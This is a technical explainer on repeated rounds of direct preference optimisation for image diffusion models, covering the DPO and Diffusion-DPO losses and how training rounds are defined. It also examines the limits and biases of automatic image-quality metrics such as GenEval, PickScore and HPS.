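# Repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation for image generators: how the gains shrink and what automatic metrics show

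## How an image generator is trained on preferences, and what a round is

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images from the web, which teaches it how pictures look and how words relate to them. The web has both good and poor pictures, and the generator learns to imitate both. Preference tuning is a second, much shorter stage meant to correct this by training the generator on comparisons, each marking the better of two images for the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard method for this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2024) adapted it to image generators in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*.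 Both groups used fixed collections of comparisons. Later researchers turned the procedure into a loop, in which the tuned generator makes new images, people or an automatic scorer compare them, and training starts again.

### Making an image out of noise

State-of-the-art image generators rest on diffusion, which *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes as two processes, one that gradually corrupts data with noise and one that learns to remove it. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added the noise in 1,000 small steps. There is no need to run the steps one after another, because a formula gives the noisy image at any step $t$ directly:

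$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. With the settings Ho and colleagues chose, the clean image is multiplied by about 0.006 at the last step, so almost none of it remains.

For each training example, the computer picks an image, a step and some noise at random, then mixes the image and noise using the formula for that step. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the mixture and the step number, plus the prompt in a text-to-image model, and predicts the noise. The denoising error is the squared distance between the true noise and the prediction, $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$, and training lowers it.

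To make a picture, the generator starts from pure noise. At each step it predicts the noise, subtracts part of it and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. The picture's loose structure emerges first and the detail later (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). Faster sampling methods need only 20 to 50 steps. Many newer systems learn to predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards an image, instead of the noise.

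An autoregressive image model instead treats the image as a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts them one at a time, each from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a language model writes text. The probability of the whole image is the product of the token probabilities, so DPO applies directly. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about autoregressive video models.

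### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $c$ and two images for it, the winner $x^w$ and the loser $x^l$. Wallace and colleagues took theirs from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of choices made by users of a web application. They dropped the ties, which were about 12% of the total, leaving 851,293 pairs that covered 58,960 different prompts. In other work, a scorer (a model that rates or compares images) picks the winner.

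To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every image has a hidden score $r$ for its prompt, and that the chance of image A beating image B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and A should win about 73% of comparisons, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, people often disagree about close pairs, so a single label on such a pair carries little information.

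Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because adding the same amount to the scores of all images for one prompt changes no prediction. Pairwise choices therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a score. They also do not establish on their own that an image scoring 12 for one prompt is better than an image scoring 11 for another.

### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model to reproduce the choices in the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the generator's outputs. They also penalised the generator for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the generator to the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

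DPO rests on the fact that this penalised problem has a known solution. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible generator is

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply the probability of each image by a factor that grows with its score. $Z(c)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible image, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also run backwards, from the generator to the score: $r = \beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(c)$. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z$ terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but the probabilities that two models assign to two images, and fitting it to the observed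 choices gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

The first fraction measures how much more likely the winner is under the generator being trained, $p_\theta$, than under the reference model. The second measures the same for the loser. Their logarithms, multiplied by $\beta$, act as the two images' scores, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into the predicted probability of the choice that people or the scorer made. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. At the start, the generator and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is one half, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

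Each training step raises the likelihood of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current ordering is. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 once the winner's score exceeds the loser's by 3, after which the pair has little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

The formula for the best generator shows the effect of $\beta$. If the reference model makes two images equally often and one scores a point higher, the best generator makes the higher-scoring image 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. A lower $\beta$ therefore lets the generator move further from the reference model for the same gain in score.

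### Denoising error in place of likelihood

The DPO loss needs $p_\theta(x\mid c)$, the probability of a finished image. A diffusion model cannot compute this probability, because countless denoising paths can produce the same image and its probability is the total over all of them.

Wallace and colleagues got round this in four moves. They compared the probabilities of whole paths instead of finished images. They used Jensen's inequality to replace the sum over all steps by an upper bound that needs only one randomly chosen step at a time. Instead of sampling the path the generator would have taken to a given image, they simply added noise to the image, which is cheap. Finally, because each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution, the comparison of probabilities came down to a comparison of squared errors. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

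$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where $e^w_\theta$ is the denoising error of the generator on the noised winner, $e^w_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference model on the same noised image, and $e^l_\theta$ and $e^l_{\text{ref}}$ the corresponding errors on the loser. (The original formula also shows the number of steps and a weighting by noise level; here $\beta$ absorbs both.)

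The way diffusion models learn justifies the substitution. Ho and colleagues used an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of an image. The bound is a sum over steps, and nearly every term is a weighted denoising error plus a constant. Lowering the error therefore raises the minimum likelihood that the bound guarantees. Intuitively, a model that can restore a picture well from a noisy version assigns a high likelihood to such pictures.

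The error is only a loose stand-in for the likelihood. Ho and colleagues obtained clearly better pictures but a slightly worse likelihood when they dropped the weights that the theory prescribes, and Diffusion-DPO also uses constant weights. A single error measurement also depends on the randomly drawn step and noise. When He, Fu and colleagues (2026) used these error differences to rank images in *SAIL*, they averaged over ten random draws.

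A worked pair shows what the loss rewards. The errors below are invented, with $\beta$ set to 2,000.

| | Winner's error: reference → generator | Loser's error: reference → generator | Value in square brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.1200 → 0.1195 | 0.1300 → 0.1303 | −0.0008 | 0.184 |
| Case B | 0.1200 → 0.1204 | 0.1300 → 0.1312 | −0.0008 | 0.184 |

In case A the generator has become slightly better at denoising the winner and slightly worse at denoising the loser. The bracket is −0.0005 − 0.0003 = −0.0008. Multiplying it by −2,000 gives 1.6, which $\sigma$ converts into a probability of 0.83, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.184. In case B the generator has become worse at both images, but more so at the loser, and the loss is the same. DPO makes the winner more likely *relative* to the loser, so the winner itself can still become less likely. *PrefPI* (2026) reports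 that Diffusion-DPO, applied repeatedly to fresh samples, was unstable until the researchers limited how far larger errors on the losers could lower the loss.

As the example also shows, $\beta$ has to be large here because the error differences are tiny. Wallace and colleagues found that values from 2,000 to 5,000 worked well. At 5,000, the bracket of −0.0008 would give a probability of 0.98, and the pair would stop affecting the generator's training sooner. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), which studies language models, tries values between 0.025 and 0.4. $\beta$ multiplies a different quantity in each kind of model, so a value that works for one can't be used to choose a value for the other.

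### What counts as a round

Wallace and colleagues described their method as offline, meaning it learns from a fixed dataset, and expected online methods to bring further progress. Later work ran the training in a loop. A round is one full cycle of obtaining preference pairs, training on them and adopting the resulting model as the starting point for the next cycle.

In SAIL, He and colleagues first tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image generator, on 50,000 human-labelled pairs. In each later round, the current generator made eight images for every new prompt. The researchers ranked the eight, kept the best and worst as a pair, mixed these pairs with some of the human-labelled ones, and trained with DPO. The current generator was both the starting point and the reference model. They ran three rounds, with 10,000 prompts in the first and 20,000 in each of the others.

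Loops differ in how they form pairs. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) always uses an image from an existing collection as the winner and the current generator's output as the loser. Fresh pairs are those in which both images come from the current generator, and reused pairs are those from a fixed set used in every round. Loops also differ in whether they replace the reference model with the newly adopted generator or keep the same one.

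Training can also repeat within a round. An epoch is one pass over the round's pairs. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps with 2,048 pairs per step, or between four and five passes over Pick-a-Pic, in a single round. A longer run that introduces its data gradually is also one round. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) splits one set of pairs into batches and adds them in stages, along with more trainable layers, while the reference model remains the pre-trained one. A second round must change either the pairs or the reference model; otherwise it is the same as a longer first round, apart from a restart of the optimiser.

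At the other extreme, online reinforcement learning generates images, scores them and updates the generator continuously, in very small batches. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) trains in nearly this way, although with a preference loss. Its generator makes a group of images for each of eight prompts, is updated using their scores, and moves on to the next eight. This differs from training in rounds only in degree, since a round shrunk to a single update would be the same thing. But a round, as used here, is large enough to produce a finished generator that its developers can test before deciding whether to continue. Papers use "iteration" for both, so three iterations of SAIL are not comparable to three of SPROUT.

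Finally, some repetition happens only when a user asks for a picture. One can generate several images and keep the one with the highest score, or reword the prompt until the result is satisfactory. *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses "multi-round" to describe adjusting an image as a user's wishes change, in one example from futuristic to romantic. None of this trains the generator, so the model is unchanged for the next prompt.

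Selecting the best images can still affect the scores used to measure training. Yuan and colleagues made five images per test prompt and scored only the best one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.82 on ImageReward, a preference score, before they trained it. A paper by He and colleagues, which mentions no such selection in its evaluation, reports −0.01 for the same generator. The two groups used different sets of 500 prompts, so selection may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is more than three times the ImageReward gain from all of SAIL's training.

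### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that further training raises the score while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. For example, if a scorer learned from human choices in which the more colourful image often won, training on its judgements will at first produce livelier pictures that people do like. Later it will produce garish ones, and the score will keep rising. DPO's training step has no separate reward model to exploit, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation would show up there, but the labels on the pairs still carry the scorer's errors into the generator. Repeated rounds may make this worse. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that when noisy preferences have pushed a model in the wrong direction and that model becomes the next reference, the next round inherits the error and can amplify it.

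Scorers may also need to change their behaviour as training proceeds. *HPSv3++* (2026) presents a scorer that takes the stage of training as an input, which is intended to keep its scores calibrated throughout. Changing only that input from the beginning of training to the end, with the images kept fixed, increased the typical spread of scores among Stable Diffusion 1.5 images for the same prompt from 0.72 to 1.05. Anyone considering another round after the first therefore needs to know how much each further round adds and whether the scores used to measure the gain can be trusted.

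## What the automatic metrics measure and where they err

An automatic metric computes a number from images without human raters. Most common metrics rate a single image on how well it matches its prompt, how attractive it is, or how likely people are to choose it. FID and LPIPS instead compare images with one another. Higher is better for every metric below except FID, where lower is better, and LPIPS, where the better direction depends on the use.

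| Metric | What goes in | Usual values |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Image and prompt | 0.24 to 0.28, often multiplied by 100 |
| VQAScore | Image and prompt | 0 to 1 |
| GenEval | Images for 553 fixed prompts | 0 to 100% |
| T2I-CompBench | Images for a fixed set of prompts | 0 to 1 in each category |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Image only | 5 to 6.5 |
| PickScore | Image and prompt | 20 to 23 |
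| HPSv2 | Image and prompt | 0.23 to 0.33, sometimes multiplied by 100 |
| ImageReward | Image and prompt | −2 to 2 |
| HPSv3 | Image and prompt | 0 to 12 |
| FID | Thousands of generated and real images | 0 upwards |
| LPIPS | Two images | 0 to about 1 |

### Prompt alignment

CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that learned from captioned images on the web. One network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training gave matching images and captions similar embeddings. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding $u$ and the prompt embedding $v$:

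$$\text{CLIPScore} = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

CLIPScore is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt. The original definition multiplies this similarity by 2.5, while papers on image generators tend to multiply it by 100. The text embedding captures which things a prompt mentions better than how those things relate. "A red cup on a blue plate" and "a blue cup on a red plate" have similar embeddings, so an image with the colours swapped scores only slightly lower. CLIP also processes only the first 77 tokens of a prompt, so later text doesn't affect the score.

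VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, assigns to the answer "yes" when asked whether an image shows the prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that VQAScore matched human ratings much better than CLIPScore did. Picking the best of three to nine images by VQAScore also improved human ratings two to three times as much as picking by PickScore or ImageReward.

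Metrics built on vision-language models do not do best in every test. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon and colleagues (2024) tested several of them, including TIFA, which checks an image against a list of questions about the prompt. They were not significantly better than CLIPScore, particularly on difficult errors that generators had made naturally. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that VQAScore was a poor source of training pairs. They used DPO to train two generators for inpainting (filling in a masked part of a picture), with a different scorer choosing the winners and losers in each run. After training on VQAScore's choices, one generator's VQAScore fell from 9.06 to 9.04 out of 10 on one test set. On the other test set, random pairs raised VQAScore more than VQAScore's own pairs did. Differences this small are probably noise. They suggest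 that the generator learned little from VQAScore's choices in that task, but they do not show that VQAScore ranks images wrongly.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaces the single similarity score with separate checks. Its short prompts fall into six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and colours assigned to two objects. An object detector looks for the objects, CLIP identifies each object's colour with the background masked, and the coordinates of the bounding boxes determine the objects' positions. Each image passes or fails, and the score is the pass rate averaged over the categories. The method can fail correct images. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table can fail because the two boxes overlap too much.

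The larger problem is benchmark drift, in which a fixed test's scores stop matching human judgements as generators change. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. When a recent generator correctly drew a table from another angle, the detector labelled it a bench. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements on images from eight generators and compared them with the automatic scores.

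| Generator | GenEval | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval ranks Bagel above Gemini, but people scored Gemini more than five points higher. When the generators were given expanded prompts, people scored Gemini at 96.7%, which leaves the test almost no room to show improvement. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem with how GenEval scored images made with the paper's own method. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. It reviewed only the failures, so the result doesn't show how many images GenEval passed by mistake.

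A generator that improves over several rounds could therefore lose GenEval points simply because its pictures look less like COCO photographs. This risk is probably smaller for loops that start from Stable Diffusion 1.5, such as SAIL, because GenEval scores were still within about three points of human judgement on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL.

T2I-CompBench tests similar abilities with prompts about colours, shapes, textures, relations and more complex scenes. It uses a different model to score each kind of prompt: question answering for attributes, an object detector for spatial relations, and CLIP similarity for other relations. The errors therefore differ between categories, and a gain of 0.05 in one isn't equivalent to the same gain in another. Kamath and colleagues note that specialised models of this kind struggle with unusual viewpoints. They also point out that a language model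 wrote some of the prompts, including one, about the flavours of an aged wine, that no picture can clearly satisfy.

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model does not end drift. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. The scores from each version matched human judgements well on images from generators older than that version, but less well on images from newer ones. The researchers propose an alternative, Soft-TIFA, which uses one question for each object, attribute, count or relation in the prompt, then combines the probabilities of the right answers. If these are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.67 but the geometric mean is 0.45, which better reflects an image with one clear mistake. Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean scored a correct image above an incorrect one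 94.5% of the time, against 92.4% for VQAScore, and its agreement with human judgements fell less on newer generators. It still gave Gemini 44.6% on the new prompts, where people gave 31.0%. It is more reliable for ranking generators than for measuring how often one is right.

### Visual appeal and human preference

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's image embedding and predicts how people would rate the picture on a scale of 1 to 10. It doesn't see the prompt, so it can't penalise a beautiful picture for showing the wrong thing. Its ratings also depend heavily on subject matter. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, noticed that product photographs inherently score low, and took the top 10% of each category separately when using the predictor to select good photographs. The choice of test prompts can affect the average score more than training does.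 In the inpainting experiments of Yuan, Shen and colleagues, the same untrained generator averaged 6.43 on one test set and 5.39 on the other, while DPO on preferences labelled by the predictor added 0.05 and 0.13.

Preference scorers are trained on the same kind of comparisons as DPO. PickScore is a version of CLIP further trained on more than 500,000 choices from Pick-a-Pic. The score is the cosine between the image and text embeddings times a constant of about 100, so a PickScore of 22 corresponds to a cosine of 0.22. Differences in PickScore can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula. HPSv2 is also a version of CLIP, trained on 798,000 choices, but its users usually report the cosine without the constant, which is the main reason the two scores look so different.

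ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model of images and text, and was trained on 137,000 comparisons. Its developers rescaled the output so that an average image scores around zero. HPSv3 replaces the older networks with a vision-language model of seven billion parameters. It predicts a bell curve of possible scores for each image instead of one value, so it can represent uncertainty where annotators might disagree. Ma and colleagues trained it on 1.17 million comparisons, and for most of its sources kept only pairs on which annotators strongly agreed. The labels are therefore cleaner, but close calls are rarer in the training data than in practice.

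All these scorers reflect the images and preferences in their training data. According to Ma and colleagues, the dataset behind HPSv2 contains no images from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0. By October 2026, *GenOlympiad* (2026) was comparing generators such as GPT-Image 2.5 Sunburst, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Pro. The older scorers may drift on images from these generators, as GenEval did.

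### Strong guidance, vivid colour and attractive faces

One bias matters especially for preference tuning, because a generator can exploit it without drawing anything better. Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance when they make an image. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

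A larger guidance scale makes the image follow the prompt more closely, but too large a value produces garish colours and visible defects. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore keep rising well past that point. For SDXL and the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score (times 100) rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the picture had started to deteriorate.

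The same paper measured how much of the apparent progress in sampling methods comes from this effect. The researchers calculated the guidance scale that each new method implicitly used, then compared the method with ordinary guidance at that scale. The published method CFG++ won 83% of HPSv2 comparisons against SDXL's default setting but only 66% against the matched setting. The researchers also designed a method to exploit the bias. It randomly blanks out parts of the prompt to make a weaker prediction, and it won 67% against the default but 47% against the matched setting. A method meant to remove oversaturation won 18% against the default.

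The aesthetic predictor mostly showed no such bias, perhaps because it does not take the prompt as input. The evidence on PickScore is inconsistent. It did not rise with the scale in one experiment, but on the largest set of prompts most methods also had lower PickScore win rates after matching. The scale affects GenEval as well. SDXL scored 55.8% at a scale of 5.5, 59.6% at 14.1 and 56.5% at 16.1.

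DPO tuning can raise a generator's scores in the same way as a higher guidance scale, by making colours stronger and making images follow the prompt more emphatically. One check that needs little compute is to raise the untuned generator's guidance scale and see how much of the gain that reproduces.

HPSv2 and PickScore score colour differently. When Yuan, Shen and colleagues trained the inpainting model BrushNet on HPSv2's choices, GPT-4 rated its colour vividness at 81.3, compared with 70.6 after training on PickScore's choices. With the newer FLUX.1 Fill, the two ratings were only about one point apart. The researchers attribute the difference to the data used to train the two scorers. In a sample of 1,000 pairs from HPSv2's dataset, the preferred images had clearly brighter light, richer composition and stronger colour than the rejected ones, whereas in Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's dataset,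 the differences were close to zero. They describe PickScore as favouring dim and muted images, but differences near zero would fit a scorer that gives colour no weight.

Some biases come from human choices. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that four widely used preference models rate attractive faces higher even when the image has visible defects. It also finds this bias in the human preference data, and its experiments suggest that the bias can override the prompt in tuned generators. A preference model that correctly predicts people's choices can therefore still lead a generator away from the face a user described.

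### Closeness to real images, and diversity

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A recognition network turns every image into a list of features. The program then calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set, where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

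With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the real images. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 gets an FID of 0.25, and so does a generator with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.5. The score therefore can't show whether a generator's images are too alike or off target.

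FID also doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, and it comes out too high when calculated from few images, so researchers often use 30,000 or more. *Guidance Matters* says that FID's features represent the rich content of modern generated images poorly. Preference tuning makes FID harder to interpret, because the reference images are ordinary photographs and DPO moves the generator away from ordinary pictures towards ones that people choose. A worse FID after tuning may reflect lost variety or new defects, or it may mean that the training worked as intended.

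LPIPS measures how different two images look. It passes both through a recognition network, takes the differences between the network's internal signals at several layers, and adds them up with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. To measure diversity, researchers generate several images from the same prompt and average the distance over all pairs (28 pairs for eight images). A falling average suggests that the generator now draws nearly the same picture each time. A high average doesn't prove that the variety is useful, because random noise and varied defects also make images differ. In restoration tasks, where there is a correct picture to recover, researchers use LPIPS to measure error, so lower is better.

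No single number covers quality, diversity and consistency with the prompt, so *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluating image generators, measures each separately. It then plots the trade-offs between them and identifies the generators that no other generator beats on every measure.

### Multimodal models as judges

A general-purpose model such as GPT-4 can also rate images or choose between two of them. Yuan, Shen and colleagues had it award up to 40 points for aesthetic quality, 30 for structural coherence and 30 for the match with the prompt. The model can apply written criteria and give a short reason for each mark, whereas PickScore gives only a number. But its marks have no fixed meaning. On one test set, GPT-4 gave untrained BrushNet 79 out of 100 and Qwen3-VL gave it 90. Repeating the evaluation changed some averages by about a point.

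A judge that chooses between two images only has to put them in order, which avoids the problem of an arbitrary scale. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) combines such choices into a ranking of generators and keeps writing new prompts so that developers cannot tune their models to a fixed list. Its results still depend on the judge, and it recommends human evaluation alongside. Showing each pair in both orders guards against a tendency to pick whichever image comes first. Kamath and colleagues object to commercial judges because companies update and withdraw them, after which nobody can repeat the measurement. If the judge changed during a loop that runs over several weeks, results from different rounds would not be comparable.

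### How often the scorers agree with people

The most direct way to test a scorer is to count how often it gives the higher score to the image people preferred in a pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Yuan, Chen and colleagues did this with pairs from 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts before using the four scorers to evaluate SPIN-Diffusion, their self-play method. Yuan, Shen and colleagues did it with 500 pairs of inpainting results that volunteers had compared.

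| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic pairs | Inpainting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 74.07% | 80% |
| ImageReward | 62.00% | 77% |
| HPS (HPSv2 for inpainting) | 61.54% | 82% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 51.89% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 86% |

PickScore had an unfair advantage on Pick-a-Pic. The pairs came from the portion of the dataset PickScore was trained on, so its training data probably included many of the same images and labels. On the inpainting pairs, which were not in its training data, HPSv2 did slightly better. The gap between ImageReward and HPS on Pick-a-Pic is too small to rank them on a sample of this size.

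The aesthetic predictor was barely better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic but 80% accurate on the inpainting pairs, probably because people judged the two sets differently. Two inpainting results share the original picture around the masked area, so people may mostly have judged which one looked cleaner, which doesn't require the prompt. Pick-a-Pic users chose between whole pictures that could also differ in content. A scorer's accuracy on one kind of pair is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, including late-round pairs, in which both images may be good.

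Perfect agreement with human choices isn't a realistic target either. Ma and colleagues put the average agreement among annotators at 59.9% in HPSv2's dataset and 76.5% in their own. When people disagree that much, a scorer that matches a single recorded choice 62% of the time may be closer to the achievable limit than it appears.

### Why the scorers are not independent witnesses

If three scorers are each right 62% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are right about 81% of the time when they all agree, but only 62% of the time if they all make the same errors. Papers that report gains on four or five scores tend to present them as separate confirmations, but the scorers have too much in common for their results to be independent.

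CLIPScore, the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all build on CLIP, so none of them can detect a detail that CLIP's embedding misses. The metrics' data also overlap. HPSv3's dataset extends HPSv2's, and Ma and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor to select the real photographs in HPSv3's dataset, so HPSv3 reflects some of that predictor's preferences.

In inpainting experiments, Yuan, Shen and colleagues trained BrushNet on pairs chosen by either HPSv2 or HPSv3, then scored it with HPSv3 on two test sets. Training on HPSv2's pairs raised the HPSv3 score from 5.75 to 5.98 on one set and from 0.40 to 1.06 on the other. Training on HPSv3's own pairs raised it to 6.01 and 0.86. A researcher who trained with HPSv2 and held out HPSv3 for evaluation would have seen a convincing improvement. But GPT-4's rating on the first set rose by only half a point with HPSv2's pairs, compared with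 more than three points with PickScore's.

Sometimes a metric shares a component with the generator it scores. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few hundred highly rated images. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score rose, while CLIPScore fell. They attributed the fall to Stable Diffusion 1.5's use of CLIP's own text encoder, arguing that any move away from the original model therefore lowers CLIPScore. They did not test this against the simpler possibility that the tuned model follows prompts less well.

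Wu and colleagues also left the scorer that had selected their training images out of the comparison, which removes the most obvious circularity. On one set of prompts, their final generator beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 90% of comparisons by PickScore, 88% by ImageReward, 83% by the aesthetic predictor and 47% by CLIPScore. Human raters preferred it 75% of the time on prompts drawn from the same set. The first three metrics were right about the direction of the change but overstated the size of the improvement.

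### Why raw scores cannot be averaged

Yuan, Chen and colleagues averaged four scores to evaluate SPIN-Diffusion. The mean rose from 7.01 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 before training to 7.41 after three rounds, but it does not show how unequally the four scores contributed to that gain of 0.40.

| Score | Before | After three rounds | Change | Share of the gain in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.198 | 22.002 | 0.804 | 50.3% |
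| Aesthetic | 5.769 | 6.248 | 0.479 | 30.0% |
| ImageReward | 0.816 | 1.124 | 0.308 | 19.3% |
| HPS | 0.2699 | 0.2759 | 0.0060 | 0.4% |

Each score's influence on a comparison of two generators depends on how far it moves between them, and HPS moves by thousandths. PickScore's high level, around 22, cancels out in the comparison, so it does not explain why PickScore dominates. If HPS had fallen back to its value before training, the mean would have been only 0.0015 lower. Multiplying HPS by 100, as many papers do, would raise its share of the gain from 0.4% to about 27% without changing the images. The researchers also used this mean to choose which of five images per prompt to score, so HPS had almost no effect on that choice either.

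Converting each difference into a win probability with $\sigma$ before averaging does not solve this. A PickScore difference of 0.8 becomes 69%, but an HPS difference of 0.006 becomes 50.15%, which is nearly a tie. One solution is to divide each scorer's scores by their standard deviation across a fixed set of images, such as outputs of the untuned generator, and to use the same divisor in every round. Another is to report a separate win rate for each scorer.

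Ranks also work for choosing images. Yuan, Shen and colleagues made 16 candidates per prompt, ranked them under each of nine scorers and averaged the ranks. This gives every scorer equal weight whatever its scale, but a near-tie counts as much as a clear difference. Equal weight is not always desirable, since leaving out VQAScore, which they considered the weakest of the nine, raised GPT-4's rating of both generators. The researchers also concluded that the mean rank could still be over-optimised, because averaging cancels only the errors that the scorers don't share.

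## Making the preference pairs for each round

The way developers build the preference pairs affects both what the generator can learn in a round and which scoring errors it picks up. Developers usually draw prompts from a pool and have the current generator make N outputs for each prompt from different random noise. A scorer then rates the outputs. The highest-scoring output becomes the winner, the lowest-scoring becomes the loser, and the developers discard the rest.

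Developers of language models also make preference pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers per prompt and having a judge model score each with a whole number from 1 to 10. Such coarse scores often tie, so the developers picked one winner at random from the top group and up to two losers from the bottom group. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep length from deciding the preference. An image loop could similarly drop pairs that differ greatly in saturation, to keep vivid colour from deciding it.

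### Sources of the ranking

The preferences most often come from an external scorer, which can be a preference model such as PickScore or a program that checks one property. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used an object detector to compare the number of objects in a picture with the number in the prompt, and text-recognition software to check written words.

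SAIL instead ranks images by the generator's own implicit reward, $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, which is high for images that tuning has made more likely. This reward is zero for every image until the generator differs from the reference model, so the loop must start with labels from another source. After that, the loop can only extend preferences the generator has already learned.

SPIN-Diffusion needs no scores, because its winners are always real images. Its signal fades as the generator's pictures come to resemble them.

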